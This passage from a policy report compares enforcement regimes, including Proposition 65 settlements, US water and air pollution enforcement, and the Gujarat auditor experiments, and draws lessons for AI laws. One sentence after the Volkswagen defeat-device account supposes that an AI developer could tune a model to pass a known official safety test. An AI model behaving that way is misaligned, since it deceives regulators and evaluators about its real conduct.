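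The study did not measure disease. Payments that private litigants made in place of penalties funded part of it, according to Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*. The institute, where three of the five researchers work, therefore benefits from the suits, but the study reports its inconvenient results clearly.

### Why some businesses reformulate and others warn

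A business can comply by reducing the exposure or by warning about it, and which is cheaper depends mostly on how its customers react to a warning. Suppose a vitamin brand earns $2 million a year in profit and would lose 5 percent of it if its bottles carried a cancer warning and its rivals' did not. The warning would cost the company $100,000 a year, so it will switch to a cleaner ingredient if that costs $60,000. The owner of a parking garage can't remove the exhaust fumes from customers' cars, and few drivers choose a garage by its signs, so the owner posts a warning.

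David Roe, the law's main author, says that once one consumer brand removed a chemical, its competitors felt they had to follow to avoid having the only product on the shelf with a warning, according to Stanford Law School. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026) reports that the attorney general credits enforcement with reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in products including infant formula, children's jewellery, ceramic tableware, artificial turf and vitamin supplements.

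Polsky and Schwarzman used government archives and interviews with companies to look for effects that lawsuits don't reveal. They found that retailers and manufacturers use the state's list to decide which chemicals to refuse and to get information about ingredients from reluctant suppliers. Suits and listings also prompted direct regulation, including limits on toxic metals in jewellery and on softeners in plastic toys. Scientific American reported that a 2025 study by the same two researchers and Jennifer Ohayon similarly found that businesses quietly dropped chemicals to avoid the warning labels.

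These studies explain how the law can reduce exposure but don't establish by how much. Companies have some reason to tell interviewers that they chose the safer option. Polsky, a former state lawyer, litigated cases under the law, and the 2020 article openly leaves out the law's disadvantages. Still, the interviews are quite consistent with the substitution pattern in the blood and urine samples. The law very probably caused many reformulations, but it is unknown how much they improved anyone's health.

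### Precautionary warnings

The burden of proof also encourages unnecessary warnings. Suppose testing a product and hiring an expert to assess the exposure would cost $5,000, while a label costs $200. The law doesn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so a business that expects the label to reduce sales only slightly will add it without testing. This is close to paper compliance, because the label protects the business from a suit without reducing its customers' exposure, and the business may still not know whether there is a risk.

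Readers learn very little from such a warning. The same words can cover an exposure slightly above the legal level and one a thousand times higher. For three decades, most warnings didn't name the chemical. Rules that took full effect in 2018 require a standard product warning to name at least one chemical and give the address of a state website, according to the California Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials' *AB 2577* (2026). Businesses could still use a short label that didn't name a chemical. The state changed that rule in December 2024 and gave businesses three years to comply.

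CalChamber argues that there are so many labels that consumers ignore the ones that matter. Polsky and Schwarzman note that supporters of the law also worry about over-warning. The concern is reasonable, because a warning that appears in every garage and on many shelves doesn't help shoppers choose between garages or products. But even if shoppers ignore the labels, the law can still reduce risk as long as manufacturers believe the labels will hurt sales. If manufacturers stop believing that, they will lose much of their reason to reformulate their products.

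Some warnings have also failed in court. In 2025 a federal judge barred the state and private enforcers from requiring cancer warnings about acrylamide, which forms when some foods are cooked, because scientists disagree about the risk and the First Amendment limits what the government can make businesses say. The state appealed, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026 the attorney general agreed to a judgment in favour of a cosmetics trade group that had challenged another cancer warning, Greenberg Traurig reports. Under Proposition 65 a business has to prove that an exposure is safe, but in these constitutional cases the state has to defend the warning. A law requiring AI developers to warn the public about disputed risks could face the same challenge.

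### Where the settlement money goes

The California Attorney General's *2017 Summary of Settlements* reports 688 settlements worth $25.8 million, of which 76 percent went to lawyers' fees and costs and 19 percent to penalties. The *2018 Summary of Settlements* reports 829 settlements worth $35.2 million, with 77.5 percent going to fees and 17.1 percent to penalties. Most of the remainder went to payments in place of penalties, like those that helped fund the study by Knox and colleagues.

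The bounty is a small part of the incentive to sue. In 2018 the average settlement included about $7,300 in penalties, so the bounty, a quarter of that, was about $1,800. Lawyers' fees averaged almost $33,000. Abolishing the bounty would probably stop few suits if lawyers could still collect their fees.

The totals have since grown. CalChamber, citing the attorney general's data, reports more than 890 settlements totaling over $26 million in 2022, and more than 1,300 totaling over $101 million in 2024. The average settlement rose from about $30,000 to $78,000, although a few very large settlements could explain much of the increase.

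Critics complain about lawyers' fees under Proposition 65, as they do in Illinois. A lawyer can earn the fee whether the business removes the chemical or just adds a label, and the label is usually easier to negotiate. The financial totals don't distinguish between these outcomes. The attorney general cautions that the summaries leave out court-ordered changes and should not be the only basis for judging settlements.

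### Filters on private suits

California's legislature can amend Proposition 65 only by a two-thirds vote and only to further the law's purposes, so it could not simply abolish private suits and instead added rules to screen them.

| Reform | What it changed | What it does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate of merit (2001) | A plaintiff must consult an expert and give the attorney general the supporting evidence | Suits over real but very small exposures |
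| Court approval of settlements (2001) | A judge must find the warning lawful and the fees and penalty reasonable | Settlements reached before anyone files a suit |
| 14-day cure (2013) | A business can end four kinds of minor case for $500 | Notices to businesses that miss the deadline |
| No-merit letter (2017) | The attorney general must tell both sides if a case appears to have no merit | A plaintiff who decides to sue anyway |
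| Public-benefit test (2026) | A judge must also find that the settlement benefits the public | Settlements that only add a warning |

The certificate of merit removes cases with no factual basis. If a court finds that there was no exposure and that the plaintiff had no credible reason to believe there was, it must treat the suit as frivolous and can impose sanctions. But the plaintiff does not have to show in advance that the exposure exceeded the legal level, because the defendant has to prove that it didn't. The business also doesn't see the evidence at this stage. For example, in *Notice of Violations of California Health & Safety Code §25249.5 et seq*, which concerns a dietary supplement, Poss (2025) sends the supporting information only to the attorney general. Bills in 2022, 2023 and 2024 to tighten the evidence requirements or show businesses more of the evidence all failed.

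A business can avoid a private lawsuit over some missing warnings if it corrects the violation within 14 days and pays $500 per site, a sum that rises with inflation, according to the statute's text in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). This cure covers warnings about alcohol served on the premises, chemicals that form when a restaurant cooks food, tobacco smoke, and exhaust in parking garages. The plaintiff gets a quarter of the payment, or $125, and no legal fees. The business can use the cure only once for the same exposure at the same site, and public prosecutors can still sue.

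This is a better design than the free cure in Texas's AI law. If a sign costs $50, a restaurant that waits for a notice pays $550 when one arrives, so waiting saves money only if the chance of a notice is below about 9 percent. The small payment still deters some violations, while the loss of fees makes these cases unattractive to lawyers. Even so, LexBlog describes a 2024 rise in notices to restaurants about alcohol, one of the four categories.

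State review of settlements has had mixed results. The attorney general reviews every settlement and often asks for changes, but the office's failure to object does not count as approval, according to its *Attorney General Position on Review of Settlements* (2026). Judges have sometimes ignored its objections. In 2024, one approved a settlement with Bumble Bee Foods that, according to the attorney general, let customers' exposure to mercury increase without warning. In another case that year, over lead in a product sold by Walmart, a judge refused to approve a $200,000 fee. The plaintiff's lawyers had sent more than 300 similar notices since 2020 and collected at least $7.08 million from lead cases, according to the National Law Review.

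Refusing a settlement also delayed its benefits, because the judge had to accept or reject the whole agreement. The 2026 reform, which became law on 27 September, lets a judge approve the rest of a settlement and decide the fee separately if the attorney general objects to the fee. That should make judges more willing to question fees. The reform also creates the public-benefit test, which would have made the Bumble Bee settlement much harder to approve. But the law presumes that a settlement passes if it reduces exposure or adds a missing warning, so lawyers still have no financial reason to insist on the cleaner product.

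The number of settlements nearly doubled between 2017 and 2024 despite these filters, though they may have removed some of the weakest cases. Reviewing cases is fairly inexpensive for the attorney general because private plaintiffs pay for the tests and the office only checks their evidence and agreements, which takes far fewer staff than finding the violations itself.

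## Water and air pollution law in the United States

When regulators fined an American paper mill for water pollution in the 1990s, violations at the large mills in the same state fell by an average of about two-thirds over the following year. Economists could measure this because the Clean Water Act makes plants report their discharges every month against numerical limits. Proposition 65 produces no such record, and neither does any AI law so far. Federal pollution law therefore gives the clearest measurements of how companies respond to fines, inspections and warnings, although some companies have learned to cheat when their pollution is measured.

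### What the permits make visible

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bars a plant from discharging pollution into a river or lake without a permit that limits how much it may release. A paper mill might have a limit of 1,000 kilograms of suspended solids a day, averaged over the month. The mill samples its own wastewater and sends the results to a state agency or to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If it reports an average of 1,200 kilograms a day, it has violated its permit, and no one has to decide what counts as "appropriate" treatment to establish the violation.

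Here a violation appears in the data whether or not anybody inspects the plant. In most fields, researchers see a violation only when an enforcer finds one, so a stricter enforcer can make compliance look worse. Companies' own reports also help private plaintiffs, who can use them as evidence. Coplan lists ease of proof among the factors that favour private suits under the act in *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators*. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that inspections and sanctions significantly reduce emissions as well as violations.

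The weakness of this data is that the plants report it themselves. Employees have a strong reason to be honest, because filing a false report is a crime that can send them to prison. But if a fine scares them into lying, the data will show better compliance even though the river is as dirty as before.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, checked whether mills hid pollution when no inspector was present. If they had, they would have reported higher discharges in months when an inspector visited, and they didn't. Compliance in the year after a fine also didn't depend on whether an inspector was present. These checks are reassuring but imperfect, because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cut its discharges for the visit, and only about 40 percent of inspections included any sampling.

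### How one fine affected other mills

Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 jurisdictions, using data from 1988 to 1996. They tracked two common pollutants, suspended solids and organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water as it decays. In those nine years, regulators made 2,132 inspections and recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. Regulators also took 44 formal actions that cost the mills no money, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders.

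The study estimated how likely each mill was to violate a limit in a given month, depending on what regulators had done in the previous two years. It separated the effect of a fine on the mill that paid it from the effect on every mill under the same regulator. It also adjusted for season, year, state, mill size and each mill's usual record, since regulators tend to inspect the worst polluters more often.

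An additional fine reduced the chance of a violation statewide by about 64 percent in the first year and 27 percent in the second through its effect on the regulator's reputation alone. Any extra effect on the fined mill was too small to detect reliably. Managers evidently saw other mills fined and concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement.

This makes fines far more effective than the fined company's response alone would suggest. Suppose a state has 20 mills, each with a 2 percent chance of a violation in any month, so the state can expect 4.8 violations a year. If a fine cuts only the fined mill's violations by two-thirds, it prevents 0.16 violations a year. If all 20 mills respond equally, it prevents 3.2, or 20 times as many.

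An additional inspection also reduced violations, but by much less than a fine, and the effect had mostly disappeared by the second year. Formal actions without a penalty had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills. This is discouraging for cure periods, because a cure notice carries no penalty by itself. A company may well correct its own violation after a letter, as most did in California and Connecticut, but the paper mill results provide no evidence that a letter to one company has much effect on others.

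The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than whether the regulator imposed one. A 1 percent larger fine was associated with only 0.11 percent fewer violations, so doubling a $48,000 fine would prevent perhaps another 7 or 8 percent. This fits the common view, which Becker reported, that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. For an AI law, it suggests that imposing a first penalty of any reasonable size could deter more violations than raising a maximum that nobody has ever had to pay.

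Violations might have fallen even without the fines if regulators fined mills after a few unusually bad months and conditions then returned to normal. The timing makes this less likely, because a fine came on average more than five months after the violation, while a mill's bad spells typically lasted no more than three. It is harder to rule out that a state became tougher in several ways at once, perhaps under a new governor, and that the mills were responding to all of them. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any of the fines, so the two-thirds figure should be treated with some caution. Without any statistical adjustment, violations were still 62 percent lower in the years after a fine.

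AI developers may respond less uniformly than paper mills do when another company is penalized. Paper mills use similar equipment under similar permits, so a manager could easily see that their own mill might be fined next. An AI developer that reads about a rival being penalized for breaking that company's safety framework may decide that its own framework is different.

### Penalties that rise for repeat violators

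The EPA treats repeat violators of the Clean Air Act much more harshly than first offenders. A plant with an unresolved violation becomes a "regular violator", which brings more inspections. If its violations are serious or repeated, the EPA can make it a "high priority violator", which brings even more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for fixing the problem. The plant leaves that status only after it resolves every outstanding violation.

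In 2011, workers at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve they should have left open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The regulator then classified the refinery as a high priority violator. The next year the refinery had another small release, much like ones it had reported before, but the regulator doubled the fine. After several more releases, the refinery invested twice in pollution control and monitoring, and it returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

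*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how much this system achieves, using records of about 108,000 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. Regular violators invested in pollution control in 4.9 percent of quarters, and high priority violators in 17.5 percent. Blundell and colleagues used the timing of these investments to estimate how costly plants found them compared with fines and inspections. For nearly all plants, an investment was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. They then used these estimates to predict what plants would do under different schedules of fines.

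| Schedule of fines | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter | Plants with high priority status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current, rising for repeat violators | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same for all violators, pollution unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| High priority fines doubled | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
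| Equal to the extra pollution damage | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

With uniform fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if the EPA collected the same amount of money. To keep pollution at its current level, the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more. (The averages look small because most plants comply and pay nothing.)

In a hypothetical case, a plant needs pollution-control equipment that costs $300,000 and lasts ten years. Under a uniform fine of $20,000 a year, it would pay $200,000 over the decade, so it keeps polluting. If the fine is instead $10,000 in the first year and $130,000 in every later year, polluting for the full decade would cost $1.18 million, so the plant buys the equipment after the first fine. The regulator collects $10,000 instead of $200,000, and the air is cleaner for nine years.

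Escalation also helps because the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs each plant. Plants with a cheap solution tend to act while the fines are still low, and the others act when the threat becomes serious. But the EPA would gain little from escalating fines more steeply, since doubling them for high-priority violators would reduce pollution damage by only about 3 percent.

These are predictions about policies that nobody has tried, and they are imprecise: the $4.04 million figure has a standard error of $1.19 million. The model relies on emissions data that the EPA collects only every three years, does not capture small improvements in how a plant operates, and holds the EPA's inspection policy fixed. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

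It supports a lenient warning for a first violation if a second brings a heavy penalty. Among the AI laws with a cure period, Colorado's is closer to this pattern than Texas's. But a lenient first penalty makes sense only if society can tolerate the first violation, as it perhaps can with a small benzene leak.

There is also direct evidence that public enforcement against air polluters has saved lives. *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument* (2019) examines a federal campaign that put a third of US coal-fired power plants under consent decrees, which are settlements that a court can enforce. The settlements greatly reduced emissions and improved local air quality, and fewer people nearby died of heart and lung disease. Electricity customers seem to have paid a substantial part of the cost. Few other studies of enforcement in any field trace the effect from a lawsuit to people's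 health.

### Who can sue under the Clean Water Act

Congress did not trust the new EPA to pursue every polluter, so it also let private parties sue. The provision reproduced in EPA's *Clean Water Act* lets a plaintiff ask a federal court to enforce a permit and impose civil penalties, which go to the US Treasury. Supporters of the bill had proposed giving plaintiffs a share, according to *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025), but Congress left that out. Winning plaintiffs can recover legal fees, but the act offers no bounty like Proposition 65's.

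A plaintiff must notify the polluter, the state and the EPA, and wait 60 days before suing. The suit cannot go ahead if the EPA or the state is already in court and "diligently prosecuting" the violation, according to LegalFix's *§ 1365. Citizen suits*. If the government's case is in federal court, the private party can still join it. Some state administrative cases also bar citizen suits, according to *Supplement or Supplant* (2022) from the Washington Legal Foundation, which usually sides with business. The paper adds that courts have generally presumed the government to be diligent and put a heavy burden on anyone who disagrees.

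A polluter can try to exploit this rule by arranging a mild case against itself. In 1992 Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and had repeatedly discharged too much mercury. Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. Its lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, the state settled for $100,000 and a promise that Laidlaw would make "every effort" to comply. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the private suit proceed. An AI law that gives public enforcers priority would need a similar test, or developers could seek out the most lenient official.

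Most private enforcers are organised groups. Gardner analysed notices sent between 2003 and 2012 and found that more than a third came from groups that had each sent at least 50. Most disputes settle before anyone files suit. A settlement often requires the polluter to pay for an environmental project, sometimes one that the plaintiff group runs, which partly replaces the bounty that Congress rejected.

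These groups don't reliably sue where the government fails to enforce the law. Gardner found that they were significantly less likely to sue where the EPA did little enforcement or where federal judges were conservative. Groups have limited money, and the EPA's findings make a case cheaper to prove. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) likewise found that private suits cluster in states with strong environmental programmes. State borders may be an exception, since a state has little reason to control pollution that flows into its neighbour. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, report evidence that nonprofits help to fill this gap, although they can do so without suing.

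Legal fees also influence whom private plaintiffs sue. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes how a few groups and even fewer law firms bring a steady stream of suits in California over rainwater runoff from industrial sites. The article takes the defendants' point of view, but the pattern resembles that of Illinois's biometric cases. Private plaintiffs tend to bring many similar cases that are cheap to prove, and these may not be the cases with the most harm at stake.

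### How Gwaltney turned notice into a cure period

The Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* turned the 60-day notice into something close to a cure period. Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. Two environmental groups sent notice in February 1984 and sued in June. By then Gwaltney had installed new equipment, and it argued that its last violation had occurred in May. The trial court still imposed a penalty of about $1.3 million.

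The Supreme Court held that the act does not allow private suits over violations that are wholly in the past. A plaintiff must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. The Court reasoned in part that the notice gives the polluter a chance to comply and so make the suit unnecessary, and that the notice would be pointless if the plaintiff could sue anyway. The lower courts later found that only Gwaltney's nitrogen violations had been continuing, and the penalty fell to about $290,000.

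Suppose a plant has exceeded its limit on 200 days and could owe up to $5 million, at $25,000 per day, the maximum at the time of the Supreme Court's Laidlaw decision in 2000. If it fixes the problem for good on the 59th day after a notice, it owes a private plaintiff nothing, but if it waits until after the suit begins, it can still owe the full amount. The Court confirmed in Laidlaw that a polluter cannot automatically end a suit by complying after it is filed.

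This cure protects the violator less than the one in Texas's AI law because it stops only the private suit, and the EPA can still seek penalties for the 200 days. The plaintiff can also check the cure in the plant's next monthly reports, whereas the Texas attorney general may have only the developer's own statement. Even so, a plant that doubts the EPA will act has a reason to wait for a private notice before it spends money on compliance.

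### Do private suits replace public enforcement?

Private suits could make regulators work harder, by embarrassing them or drawing their attention to a polluter, or could let them do less because somebody else is doing the job. Comparing places with many suits to places with few cannot settle this, because the groups that sue prefer to do so where the government is already active.

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, used differences between courts to try to isolate the effect of private suits on public enforcement. The method works only if some courts attract more private suits for reasons unrelated to how active the local regulator is, and if the courts don't influence regulators in some other way. The second condition is hard to prove.

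Langpap and Shimshack found that private suits led regulators to monitor more but to impose significantly fewer sanctions. This is worrying because fines deterred the paper mills much more than inspections did. Total deterrence may not have fallen, however, because a private suit can also be expensive for the polluter and may deter competitors who hear about it. The study measured what regulators did, so it doesn't show whether the rivers became cleaner.

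Legislators who create a private right of action risk giving themselves or their successors an excuse to cut the public enforcement budget. The private groups in Gardner's data relied partly on violations that the EPA had identified, so they may bring fewer cases too if the agency scales back its work.

### When companies that promise to police themselves improve

Since the 1990s the EPA has offered lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation generally has 21 days to disclose it and 60 days from discovery to correct it. If the company meets all the conditions, the EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation, but it can still collect whatever the company saved by not complying. A company that saved $200,000 by delaying a filter could still owe that amount. The guaranteed cures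 in Texas and Colorado have no equivalent provision for recovering savings.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined whether industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

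The two findings may both hold, despite seeming to conflict, because watching a company is different from threatening it. A plant that volunteers under general scrutiny may want to improve, while one that volunteers when regulators are about to penalise it may mostly want to avoid the penalty. Companies chose whether to join, so some of the difference probably reflects how they already differed.

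This is useful evidence about paper compliance, because Edelman's study of civil rights offices could not show when such structures had real effects. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that the safety frameworks the frontier AI laws require will work best for developers that already have good practices and know somebody is checking. The frameworks are least likely to reform careless developers, which most need reform.

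### Pollution on the days nobody measures

Many government air monitors for fine particles take a sample only once every six days, and the EPA publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to compare sampling days with the other five, and found that particle pollution in the monitored areas was about 1.6 percent lower on sampling days. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so deliberate timing is the most plausible explanation.

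The gap was larger when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. They have a reason to, because industry faces stricter rules in a county that fails the standard. The average difference of 1.6 percent is small, but it can make a county just above the limit appear to comply. Monitoring every day or keeping the schedule secret would remove the opportunity to cut pollution only on monitored days.

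Volkswagen cheated on a much larger scale. US regulators tested new diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as speed, duration and steering wheel position. It then switched the pollution controls fully on, and every American model with the software passed. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

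The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, started the work that exposed the fraud. It expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It paid researchers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three diesel cars carrying portable emissions-measuring equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it.

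The researchers had found the excess emissions but not the cause. California's air regulator and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California's engineers tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of an earlier settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or fix the cars.

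The discovery depended on outsiders who could obtain the cars and test them in conditions the manufacturer had not chosen. California's regulator also had the laboratory and engineers to show that the recall had failed, and the power to keep new cars off the market. An AI developer that knows exactly how an official safety test works could similarly tune a model to pass it. Outsiders could catch this in a model that is on sale, but they would have no access to one that the developer uses only internally.

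## Pollution inspectors, auditors and citizen complaints in India and China

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For one common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while independent readings showed that 59 percent did. When researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, audit reports became much more accurate and the dirtiest plants polluted less.

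A second experiment tested more frequent inspections in Gujarat, and a third tested citizen complaints across China. All three assigned plants to the new system at random, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect than most of the American comparisons.

### Auditors who worked for the polluter

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's high court was dissatisfied with the results of inspections and ordered that the plants most likely to pollute also get a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

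Plants chose their own auditors and negotiated the fees, though the rules looked strict in other ways. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples.

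The auditors' reports clustered just below the limit. For fine particles from boilers, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the independent readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a passing number than to measure a very low one. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported that roughly 85 percent of readings met the limit, while about 56 percent of the independent readings did.

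The regulator considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry then asked the high court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring them, but the court refused.

### Four changes to the audit market

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them had to use a reformed system while the other 240 kept the old one.

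| | Old system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which re-measure a random 20 percent without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

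The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some auditors still understated pollution. In the reformed group, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

The sample was too small to test each change separately, but some evidence suggests which ones mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump in the old system. The re-checks also seem to have had their own effect. When the colleges began visiting some plants in the old system near the end of the experiment, auditors whose readings there had just been checked reported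 more accurately.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group, so better auditors can't explain the results. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have produced more honest reports. Becker and Stigler argued in 1974 that well-paid enforcers are less corrupt when somebody supervises them, because they have more to lose. Without supervision, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client.

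The changes also reinforce each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, re-checks don't stop an auditor from attracting business with a reputation for leniency. If the state assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, auditors will keep inventing numbers.

### Why only the dirtiest plants improved

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and air pollution showed no clear change.

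A result in standard deviations doesn't show how dirty some plants were. One measure of organic waste in water had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre, but readings at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. For that pollutant, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the limit. A plant could cut its waste from 400 to 340 and still be far above the legal limit. This is why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

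Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10 percent of cases when its inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70 percent when they found one above ten times the limit.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations. About 30 percent of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, and under the old system the dirtiest seem to have been especially likely to skip filing, much as some New York employers with bad bias audits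 declined to publish them. The experiment also lasted only two years, so the auditors had little time to start colluding with the people who checked them.

The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They call these numbers tentative because the value of cleaner water is uncertain and the costs include only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

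In January 2015 the regulator issued new audit guidelines with random assignment of auditors, fees that plants can't negotiate, and random checks, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. IGC, a research centre, helped fund the study. The old system had good rules on paper too, so the guidelines alone are weak evidence that auditors across the state now tell the truth.

### Twice as many inspections, almost the same pollution

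The same researchers also tested whether the regulator only needed to inspect more often. They took 960 plants, including those in the audit study, and randomly chose half for extra visits. The regulator had been inspecting about 40 percent of the plants less often than its rules prescribed. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, each chosen plant was guaranteed one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three extra visits a year on average.

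Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra visits roughly doubled the inspection rate but increased compliance only slightly. The share of readings within the limit rose from about 61 to 65 percent, a change barely distinguishable from chance, and the shares below two, five and ten times the limit didn't detectably change (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). Most likely, a few plants just over the limit moved to just under it, while the worst polluters continued as before.

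Random visits were a poor way to find the worst polluters. When inspectors chose where to go, they concentrated on plants they suspected, so half of all plants got less than one visit a year while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. If ten of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the inspectors can make 20 visits, only two random visits on average will reach an extreme polluter. Ten will if the inspectors follow their suspicions and are right half the time. Using a statistical model of the plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

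Inspectors knew more about which plants were polluting heavily than the regulator's own readings showed. In the year after the experiment, among plants that had not received the extra visits, those with readings of at least five times the limit in the researchers' private survey got about 0.7 more inspections than plants within the limit. The average was 1.4. The regulator had never seen that survey, and the pattern held after accounting for the regulator's own recent readings. Perhaps the inspectors relied on neighbours' complaints or visible smoke.

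Even so, their information was poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Simulations in the supplement suggest that a regulator with little information should send most of its inspectors to the few plants that look worst, while a better-informed one can spread its visits to reach plants that could clean up cheaply.

These results count against rules that make a regulator inspect every company equally often or choose them by lottery. Such rules are meant to stop inspectors from sparing friends or taking bribes. The experiment suggests that in this agency, on average, discretion did more good than harm, but it doesn't rule out some corruption. Random visits also show how common violations are, which targeted visits can't do, so an enforcer could make perhaps a fifth of its visits random and choose the rest itself.

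Regulators also have more work to do after they find a violation. The supplement follows one plant through four inspections and two closure orders over more than nine months. The regulator inspected the plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close four months later. The plant installed new equipment within 16 days. Inspectors came back twice and evidently found the improvement inadequate, and the regulator ordered another closure in May. The plant then changed its production process, inspectors visited again, and it got permission to operate in late June.

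The study also tested a much cheaper method. Shortly before the final survey, the regulator sent some plants a letter reminding them of their duty to meet the limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. It was a weaker test than a cure notice would be, because it didn't accuse the plants of anything and they had only about a month to respond. Still, the result fits the American finding that warnings to paper mills had no detectable effect without a fine.

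### Complaints on Chinese social media

Chinese regulators have the reliable measurements that Gujarat's regulator lacked. Automatic monitors record the emissions of 24,620 major industrial plants every hour, and the readings appear on public websites. Regulators can therefore see violations without visiting the plants, yet more than a third of the monitored companies broke the limits at some point in 2019.

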